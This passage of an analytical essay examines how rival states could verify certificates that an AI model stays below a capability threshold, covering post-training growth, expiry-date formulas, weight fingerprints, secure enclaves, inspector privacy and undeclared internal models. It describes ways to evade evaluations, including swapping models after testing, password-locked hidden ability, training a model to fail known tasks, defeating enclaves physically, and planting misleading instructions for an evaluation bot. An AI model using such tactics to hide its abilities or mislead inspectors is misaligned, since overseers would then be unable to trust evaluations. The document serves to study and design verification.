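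The researchers barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which its original training had already targeted. The researchers also tried training it on a stronger model's solutions and having it choose the best of several next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

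OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

This is the best evidence that a certificate could remain valid after further training. If a competent developer has already trained a model extensively, more training may add little. But Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not have trained such a model from scratch, and a state with its own AI project can. Their training data was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they note that scaffolds that delegate work to other agents have helped in other studies. They also did not test the model's ability to do AI research, which rivals may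 fear most, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### More computation for each task

A model can get stronger without any change to its weights if its owner pays for more computation when using it. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to a model's hacking score, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites other studies with the same pattern. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model in which computation at the time of use can replace training computation one for one. Under that assumption, if inspectors tested an AI model at $10 per attempt and its owner later spent $160 per attempt, it would perform like a model trained with 16 times as much computation and tested at $10.

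Davidson and colleagues describe an older result in which a small programming model generated a million candidate solutions to each problem. It did better than a model that was trained with about 100 times as much computation but generated only a thousand. The small model had no extra training, so an inspector watching for further training would have noticed nothing.

More computation does not always help. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss vote on the answers to biology questions, the scores did not improve. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

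### Teams of certified models

Developers can also have several copies of a model share the work. One copy divides a job into parts, others do them, and another checks the results. Suppose a job has ten stages and a model gets each stage right 80 per cent of the time. Working alone, it completes the job about 11 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If a second copy reliably spots failures and sends each one back for a second attempt, the success rate per stage rises to 96 per cent, and the job is completed about 66 per cent of the time (0.96<sup>10</sup>).

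Real teams will gain less than this if the copies make the same mistakes, since the checker will then overlook the worker's errors. A team of different models may do better. One certified model might be good at finding flaws in software but bad at exploiting them, while another is good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them. Each would fail a test that requires both skills, but together they might pass, so inspectors would have to test them together. Ten certified models can form 45 different pairs and 120 different groups of three, and each of these can be organised in different ways.

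A time horizon also does not measure how many tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could easily do the problems separately. A state with enough chips can run 1,000 copies of a model at once, so a modest time horizon may be enough to search a rival's software for flaws if each search would take a person an hour.

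### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Davidson and colleagues describe a small model called Orca, which learned from answers and detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training took about 2.5 per cent of the computation originally used to train the student. Afterwards, Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had taken about ten times as much computation to train.

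A model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it. The owner of a certified model can therefore use it to bring weaker models up to about the same level, and these new models would have no certificate. Training the certified model to imitate a stronger one might also push it past the threshold, and the stronger model could be another country's publicly available model.

When a computer can check the answers, developers can improve a model without a stronger model to teach it. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, models wrote and solved programming puzzles, a program ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the models on the solutions that worked. The smallest model improved more than it would have with 22 times the training computation.

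Other attempts at distillation have disappointed. Training gpt-oss on the stronger model's solutions did not make it better at hacking. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on a reasoning model's worked answers with students trained on ordinary ones. For the same training computation, none of the reasoning students matched the ordinary ones on general-purpose data, and the reasoning students' answers were 7 to 15 times as long. This might deter a company deciding how to spend a training budget, but an inspected state has already paid for the certified model, and among models of the same size the reasoning students did better.

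### Working out an expiry date

Inspectors can allow for growth by giving each certificate an expiry date. Let *h* be the measured time horizon, *e* an allowance for incomplete elicitation, *L* the threshold, *r* a factor held in reserve, and *d* the time in which horizons double. The certificate should then lapse after

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L* / (*h* × *e* × *r*))

A model might have a measured horizon of 10 hours, which the inspectors double to 20 in case they failed to bring out its full ability. The threshold is 160 hours, three doublings away. If horizons double every four months, the model reaches the threshold in 12 months. If the inspectors keep another factor of two as a safety margin, only two doublings remain, and the certificate must lapse after eight months.

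The assumed doubling time of four months is close to the recent trend. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, but 197 days over its whole record. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on computation. Naam argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends suggested.

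There is also evidence that growth is speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. It says this estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The table applies these rates to the example.

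| Growth | Doubling time (months) | Threshold reached (months) | Correct expiry (months) | Horizon after eight months (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the assumed pace | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 320 |
| 1.4 times the assumed pace | 2.9 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 139 |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 93 |
| Assumed pace | 4.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 80 |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 4.3 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 73 |
| METR's trend over its whole record | 6.5 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 47 |

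The reserve of two protects the rival as long as growth is at most 1.5 times as fast as the inspectors assumed. At twice the assumed pace, the model crosses the threshold after six months and keeps its certificate for another two months. If growth is slower than assumed, the inspectors only have to retest a harmless model earlier than necessary. A rival has much more to lose if the inspectors underestimate growth, so it would want them to assume a fast rate.

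Growth may also speed up while the certificate is in force. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the first doubling in the example takes four months and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the model reaches the threshold after 9.8 months. If each later doubling takes 40 per cent less time, the model reaches it after 7.8 months, a few days before the certificate lapses.

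The starting measurement may also be wrong. If the human task times make it too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the model's horizon is really 23 hours. The allowance for elicitation doubles that to 46 hours, and the model reaches the threshold after about 7.2 months. The reserve is not quite large enough to cover this error alone. However, the error would cancel out if the states had set the threshold using the same tasks and human times.

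METR's trend describes successive new models, many of which have had a new main training run, rather than one set of weights. A certified model may improve much more slowly than the trend if its owner changes only the scaffold, or it may improve abruptly and then not at all if it goes through a new round of post-training. The date is more useful as an estimate of when the project will have any model over the threshold.

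### Keeping a margin

The reserve in the example is one form of safety margin. Inspectors can also build a margin into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues cite a policy that Anthropic published in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and the warning level as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The policy set that level below the point of danger so that the company could act before later improvements made the model dangerous.

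A margin can be used up before anyone agrees that it has been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may tolerate this because the threshold is only meant as a warning, but a rival state would want to know how much of the margin was left.

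Wider margins burden the inspected state more. If the inspectors in the example used a margin of a factor of eight instead of two, the model would fail on the day of the test.

### Renewals and retests

Inspectors may be unable to renew an eight-month certificate when it expires. If the model grows as expected, its measured horizon will by then be 40 hours. The inspectors double that for elicitation and double it again for the reserve, which brings them to the 160-hour threshold, so they cannot renew the certificate at all. If growth has been half as fast, the measured horizon will be 20 hours, and they can renew for four months. The two states can therefore extend their period of reassurance only if growth is slower than expected or they agree to raise the threshold.

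The retest may also be less precise than the first test. In the example, renewal depends on telling a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since added longer tasks, but inspectors would have to keep adding them.

Inspectors could retest a model after a set amount of further training instead of on a fixed date, but the amount is hard to choose. A trigger at 1 per cent of the original training computation would have missed every improvement in the first table except learning from a larger model. A trigger at 0.01 per cent would catch all the training in that table, but also much routine work. Neither trigger would catch a new scaffold or a larger budget per task, so the certificate would need separate limits on those.

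Frequent retests take a lot of time. METR runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 attempts. In theory that takes a day, but software breaks and people have to check for cheating, so a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer who updated a model every month could spend up to half the year under inspection. The inspected state would have to either hold back each new version until the inspectors finished or use it without a valid certificate, and an unexplained lapse in certification might alarm a rival.

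Inspectors could also test for growth in advance, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would fine-tune the model as hard as they could and certify it only if the stronger version also passed. This would cost millions of dollars, but the certificate would be more likely to stay valid. It might also produce the model that the rival fears, inside the inspected state's own data centre. OpenAI could choose not to release its retrained weights, but inspectors would have to make sure that theirs were destroyed and that nobody had copied them or learned how to repeat the training.

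### Limits on further training

States could instead restrict post-training itself. Scher and Thiergart focus on detecting large main training runs, but they expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the use of models too. The findings of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that agreements may need to cover post-training, since models could keep improving at mathematics even if the main run were capped.

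Small amounts of training are difficult to detect. One method Scher and Thiergart favour is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands train a model together. But fine-tuning may not need thousands of chips. By common estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and 1 per cent of that is 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a single group of 128 could do that much training in about six weeks.

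The simplest rule would be to freeze the weights, so that any change voids the certificate. This would stop growth through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation into the certified model, which could then grow stronger only through a better scaffold, a larger budget or teamwork. But it would also stop the developer from correcting faults or training the model to refuse requests from terrorists, which rivals would presumably want. Inspectors would also need a way to check, months later, that the data centre was still running the weights they had tested.

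## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

An inspected state can also cheat by giving inspectors a weaker model on the day of the test, or by letting them test the real model and replacing it after they leave. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this takes less skill than the Volkswagen fraud. Volkswagen's software had to infer from the steering wheel, the speed and other signs that a car was being tested. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, and it controls the model throughout.

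Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A mismatch between the tested model and the one in use therefore doesn't prove fraud. Inspectors need a way to recognise a model and, ideally, to tell a routine update from a substitution.

### A worked example of a fingerprint check

The main check that Scher and Thiergart propose uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to work out a model's weights from its fingerprint. A state can therefore reveal the fingerprint without giving away the model.

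Suppose inspectors test a model in March. The machine running the test computes one fingerprint for the model's weights and another for the code that runs them, and the inspectors record both on the certificate. In June they return, pick a server that is handling the state's ordinary work, and have it fingerprint the weights and code in its memory. If both fingerprints match the certificate, the server is using exactly the weights and code that the inspectors tested. If the state had substituted a weaker model for the March test, the fingerprints would differ. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper describes using the method to detect this kind of substitution.

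The match covers only one server at one moment. Another server may hold a different model, and engineers can load a new one that evening. The fingerprints also don't cover anything the inspectors left out of them, such as a better scaffold or a larger budget for each task. They don't show that the March score was right either, because a model that performs at full strength only when given a password has the same fingerprint with or without it.

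Suppose that in April the engineers fine-tune the model to stop it from giving wrong drug doses, which changes some of the weights very slightly. The new fingerprint begins b09a and is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated file's would be. Inspectors cannot tell from the fingerprint alone whether the engineers corrected a fault or installed a far stronger model. The same problem arises if the engineers compress the model by storing each weight less precisely so that it needs fewer chips.

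In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that a protected machine load the original model, compress it, fingerprint both versions, and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. They suggest that a similar step could cover fine-tuning.

Inspectors would still have to choose which version of the model to test, because a state that wanted a low score could offer a compressed version and use the full one. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

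### Getting a machine to tell the truth

The inspected state owns the machines and could program one to report whatever fingerprint the inspectors expect. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest running both the test and the model's everyday work inside trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how inspectors can come to trust an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs a report listing the fingerprints. The report must include a new random number sent by the inspectors, which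 stops the state from replaying an old report. The inspectors compare the fingerprints with ones they computed themselves from published source code, and they send their questions only if everything matches. The enclave encrypts its memory, so the owner of the building can't read the questions and the inspectors can't read the weights.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible several checks were and how long each would take to develop:

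| Check | Feasibility | Development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own results | High | Under 1 year | Gives very little confidence alone |
| Comparing fingerprints from enclaves | Medium | 1–4 years | Chips may not withstand attack by a state |
| Signed history of changes to the model | Medium | 1–3 years | Every layer of hardware and software must be secure |
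| Repeating the test through the deployed service | Medium | Under 1 year | The strongest models may have no public service |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years | Hard to secure |
| AI that examines secrets and reports only a result | Medium | 1–4 years | A capable enough AI may not be trustworthy |

### What has changed in the hardware

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's enclaves worked only on a single chip, which is too small for the largest models. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors, where it was about 100 times slower than on an AI chip and cost nearly 22 times as much. In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* still called it impractical to run a large model entirely inside enclaves.

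The slowdown has since fallen sharply. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and encrypted links between them. With well-configured software, the protection slowed the use of a model by 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. The eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for more than a trillion weights at one byte each. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, or how it performs when a model is spread over several servers.

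Evaluators have also begun to use enclaves on commercially valuable models. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute AISI used only GPT-2, a tiny model that had long been public, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues report a 2026 trial that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, and unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and marked the answers.

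This trial is the closest anyone has come to the inspection that Scher and Thiergart describe, but it required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the company running the computers and the maker of the chips don't conspire against them. Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the service that checked the enclave's signed report. Some of its code was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

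Physical access is a more serious problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that researchers showed in October 2025 that somebody who can handle a server can defeat the latest enclave protections of all three leading chipmakers at low cost. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product is not designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. That may be reasonable for a bank renting space in a guarded data centre, but an inspected state can work on its own machines for months. If it extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign a false report about any model.

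Harack and colleagues advise assuming that a great power with unrestricted physical access can defeat any control built into the hardware. They suggest that both sides watch the chips from the factory onwards, or put them in enclosures that reveal tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, in which secure hardware would verify which evaluations a developer ran, at what point in training, and with what results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for such hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

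Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American, so Chinese inspectors would have to take an American company's word that a chip was genuine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the result it trusts. But every additional system also holds the model's weights and the test questions, and a leak from any one system would expose both.

### Checking between visits

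Harack and colleagues propose a check that relies less on the chips' secret keys. The inspectors' computer would send every declared chip a random problem at the same moment. Only a chip that already had the certified weights in memory could solve it within about a twentieth of a second. Loading the weights takes at least several seconds, so a chip running another model would answer late. To cheat, the state would have to keep an equally powerful chip standing by for each one it misused. Harack and colleagues leave the design of a suitable problem to future work.

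They also suggest checking a random sample of the model's work. The state's computers would commit to a fingerprint of every question and answer at the time. Later, inspectors would choose some of these exchanges, run the questions again on the certified model in a secure facility, and compare the answers. If 1 per cent of the recorded answers had really come from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

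1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The method requires the certified model to give exactly the same answer twice, which takes careful engineering because models normally choose their words partly at random.

A signed version history would deal with the April update in the example. Engineers would record each change to the model in a log that they could not secretly rewrite, much as programmers track changes to software. Inspectors could check whether the June model came from the March one with only a few changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could limit how much a model may change after its test. But a small amount of training can add a lot of ability, so inspectors would have to retest some models even with a perfect log.

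Inspectors could check where the certified weights came from by re-running part of the training. The state would declare its data and code and keep its checkpoints. Inspectors would repeat part of the run, including the last stretch, on machines they trust, and compare the fingerprint of the result with that of the model in use. A match would show that the model came from the declared run. However, repeating a training run does not normally produce exactly the same weights, and one different digit changes the whole fingerprint. Either the state would have to train in a way that removes this variation, or inspectors would have to accept weights that are only close. Scher and Thiergart also suggest repeating some of the tests that a developer says it has run.

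Without special hardware, inspectors could repeat their test through the service that ordinary users see. Similar scores would suggest that the service runs the same model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would help much between states, which may keep their best models for internal use. They suggest that an inspector could instead borrow the account of one of the developer's employees and watch for changes. But two different models can get similar scores, and a state that recognised the inspector's questions could send them to the certified model and everyone else's to a stronger one. Inspectors also can't rely on the labels that companies attach to their models' answers, because *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found the same "system fingerprint" label on answers from differently named models.

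Commercial services could in principle attach a signed enclave report to each answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the main AI services of Google and Amazon do not offer this to customers.

Finally, inspectors could sit beside the state's researchers during the test. Scher and Thiergart consider this better than accepting the developer's own report. The inspectors could make sure that the team ran the agreed tasks and ask it to repeat any test with a suspicious result. But someone watching text appear on a screen can't see which weights produced it. To find out, the inspector needs access to the code and the machines, and the state will worry about what else the inspector might learn. Moving the test to a data centre that both sides trust protects the state's secrets better, but the state could still bring the wrong model.

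### What each side has to hide

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if both overlaps,

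*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub>,

contain something.

The owner guards the model's weights and design, the training methods and data, and any version without safeguards. Inspectors want access to much of this because they may need to fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity to find hidden abilities. Identifying the version is one of the easier tasks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary number that reveals nothing about how the developer made it.

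The second overlap arises because the owner wants assurance that the inspectors are keeping to the agreed limits and not copying the model. The easiest way to get it is to watch everything they type, which reveals their questions, even though the owner has no direct need to see them. Inspectors have good reason to hide these questions. A state that knew the hacking tasks in advance could train its model to fail them and leave the rest of its hacking skill intact. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information or show how much the inspectors' own government knows.

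Secrecy makes the test less thorough, though. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it realised after an early audit by the group now called METR that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. An honest state's engineers likewise can't give much advice about a test they aren't allowed to see.

In the Google trial, the two sides used software that runs a program only after both have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the software can check that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google's proprietary code did not fully meet this condition.

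A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust in the machine. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that such a proof lets someone check that a claim is correct without learning anything more about the hidden data. Harack and colleagues think these proofs might be ideal for some questions, but judge that current methods need far too much computing power to use at scale.

### Test questions that spy

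Better secrecy for the inspectors also makes it easier for them to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who tests whether a military model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern. The answer has nothing to do with the treaty, but the inspector's government may be able to use it to hide its tanks. If an enclave conceals the questions, the inspected state cannot see what the inspector is testing.

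The state could demand a program that screens the questions for spying. The inspectors would then want to check that program in case it leaked the questions, and the state would want to verify that check. Harack and colleagues compare this to the political problem of who watches the watchers and do not claim to have solved it.

They suggest ways to make spying riskier. Experts from neutral countries could read the questions. Several governments could write screening programs independently and compare the results. The inspectors could also commit to their questions by handing over a fingerprint of them before seeing the state's screening program. Inspectors who were spying would then have to let the program run and risk exposure, or refuse a check that looked harmless to everyone else. Each program would work only once, because inspectors who had seen it could write their next questions to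 get past it.

The inspected state could also veto any test, though inspectors would learn as little from a veto as from any other refusal. Harack and colleagues recommend that states develop the testing machinery in public and keep only the questions secret, which would at least limit disputes to the questions.

### Inspectors who report one bit

Another way to protect secrets is to let an inspector see a great deal but report very little. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI verifier that would work this way. They prefer an AI because human inspectors might learn or leak something by accident. A computer's memory, unlike a person's, can also be wiped after an inspection.

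Harack and colleagues describe how people could still do it. The assessors would work in a neutral data centre that both states had checked, and would send out only a yes or a no for each judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far outside. Afterwards, the assessors might be banned for some years from working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case, they would live on an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

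Scher and Thiergart propose that the two states jointly build an "Evaluations Bot". Besides putting a fixed list of questions to a model, it could fine-tune the model, try a new line of attack when one failed, and follow up odd results. Enclaves can protect such open-ended testing only if both sides somehow agree in advance on what code may run. Building the bot together could give each state some confidence that the other had not trained it to leak secrets or overlook violations. The bot would also need to resist manipulation, since the inspected state could plant misleading instructions in the files the bot had to read.

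One-bit reports make it practically impossible to steal a model through the inspection. A thousand verdicts contain at most a thousand bits, whereas a trillion weights at one byte each contain eight trillion bits. But a single bit can reveal whether a model recognises a camouflage pattern. The states would therefore have to agree on which questions the bot may answer, as well as how long its answers may be.

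With only a verdict, the rival also could not judge the quality of the test. Its engineers would not know whether the model had stayed below the threshold by a factor of two or of ten, or how thoroughly the bot had tested it. The states could allow a few more yes-or-no answers, such as whether the model was also below half the threshold and whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out.

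## Why certifying a model does not certify the project

Even a perfect verdict from a bot that both states trust would cover only the models the inspected state handed over. A rival fears the project as a whole, which may have a stronger, undeclared model or be a few weeks from making one.

### Models that never leave the company

An AI developer usually has more models than it sells. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360 checkpoints. Developers may then try several kinds of post-training on the last one. The next model is often already in training while customers use the current one. If inspectors take two weeks to test a checkpoint from the middle of a 90-day run, the model will have completed about another sixth of its training by the time they finish.

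Several of the best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from models that the public could not use. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all written by an internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Constantin reported the next day in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that OpenAI had not released that model.

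The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science. The first is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the second is to find the shortest routes between all points in a network. Researchers had tried for decades to improve substantially on the textbook methods, and much of the field worked on the assumption that nobody could. An internal research model at Anthropic found the crucial algorithm, while Alman and Vassilevska Williams had the public version of Claude.

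Around the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems. Willison (2026) quotes the company as crediting "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Inspectors who had tested only the models then on sale would have missed that model.

No treaty required these companies to declare anything, so they were not cheating. Outsiders learned what the models could do because the companies chose to publish the results. But a government whose internal model had found a way into a rival's power grid would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

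Companies may also keep their best models in-house for good. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that they may have strong strategic and economic reasons to do so, above all to automate their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that by April 2026, developers were increasingly using highly capable models in this way with little outside oversight. New rules in California, New York and the European Union call for periodic private reports, but a rival government would not normally see them.

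A treaty would have to define which models a state must declare. A rule covering only released models would miss the strongest ones, but inspectors could not test every checkpoint. States could instead declare every large training run and let inspectors choose which checkpoints to test.

A finished model is easy to hide, because a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive. Training such a model takes thousands of chips and usually months, so inspectors have a much better chance of noticing the training than of finding the file.

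### Four claims about a project

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, breaks the inspection of a whole project into four claims. If all four are true, every large-scale use of AI chips in the country complies with the agreement. Large-scale here means thousands of chips running for several months.

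| Claim to verify | How a state could cheat | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The state trained and used its declared models as it says | It lies about how it made a model | Fingerprints, repeating part of the training |
| The declared models have the required properties | It declares a model that is over the threshold and hopes nobody notices | Capability evaluations |
| Known data centres do no undeclared large-scale work | It trains a second model on declared chips | Chip logs, network taps, power meters |
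| No hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips exist | It builds a secret site | Chip tracking, satellite images, informants |

Capability evaluations address only the second claim. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors with a perfect set of tests could still not know about hidden models they ought to test.

They also argue that such a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of declared models over the threshold, but only 20 per cent of secret training runs in known data centres. A careful cheat would choose the secret run and have an 80 per cent chance of success. That chance would stay the same even if inspectors improved their model tests to catch 99 per cent of declared models over the threshold.

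*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect hidden training in a known data centre whose operator claims only to be answering users' questions. The method looks for synchronous training, in which the chips work in step. The strongest attack in the study was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, and it needed 93 per cent more computing power to train an equally good model. The method would help most where a data centre is not allowed to train models at all. If it is allowed to train some models, inspectors also have to find out which model a run is producing.

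Small-scale use is harder to detect. Baker and colleagues doubt that power meters could reveal a hidden model running on a few chips, because its power use would fall within the margin of error. They also doubt that interviews or whistleblowers would reliably expose it, since so few people would need to know about it.

### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues adapted their four claims from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA had to learn to distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything is true, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out.

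Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and allow the IAEA to check it. For the first two decades, inspectors mainly checked whether the declared material was still where it should be. They normally visited agreed points in declared buildings and could rarely look elsewhere.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they kept finding the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. Inspectors soon uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators like those the United States used in the Manhattan Project. When they tried to photograph trucks removing some of this equipment from a military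 site in June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting.

Governments had asked the earlier inspectors to account for declared material, and the inspectors had done much of that. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more ways to check that a state's declaration is complete. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to check for particles of uranium or plutonium.

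The IAEA still words its annual findings according to how much it has been able to check. If a state has only the older type of agreement, the agency concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, but it can conclude that *all* nuclear material did if the state has also accepted the protocol and passed a broader evaluation. A certificate for a declared AI model resembles the weaker finding because it covers only what was declared.

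Inspectors would find completeness harder to check for AI than for nuclear material in at least one respect. Enriching uranium tends to leave particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a data centre may look the same after training a forbidden model as it did before, especially if its owner has deleted the logs. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

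### The doubt that testing cannot remove

In the invented example in which a rival initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a model was over the threshold, a pass on an honest test reduced it to 2.3 per cent. Suppose the rival also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the project has an undeclared model over the threshold. If the two possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them is true is

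1 − (1 − 0.023) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. A second test whose errors were independent of the first would lower the doubt about the declared model to 0.5 per cent, but the total would still be 10.4. Even a perfect test would leave 10 per cent. If the two possibilities are not independent, the total can vary between 10 and 12.3 per cent, but no amount of testing the declared model can bring it below 10.

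A mediocre search for undeclared models would do more. If such searches found half of all undeclared models and never raised a false alarm, a search that found nothing would reduce the rival's 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, and the total to about 7.4 per cent.

A pass might even make the rival slightly more suspicious. A state with a strong secret model would take care to show inspectors a weak one that was sure to pass, while in the example only 87.5 per cent of all models passed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a secret model after a pass is then

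0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.875) ≈ 0.113

or about 11 per cent, up from 10. The effect is small here, but it would be larger if the declared model were surprisingly weak. A state with 200,000 chips that presents a model it could have trained on 5,000 will have to explain what the others were doing.

### What a rival can see from outside

To bring the 10 per cent down, a rival has to look for things that the inspected state has not declared. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's AI projects well enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to work. This proposed system of deterrence by sabotage requires each country to notice when the other is getting close to superintelligence.

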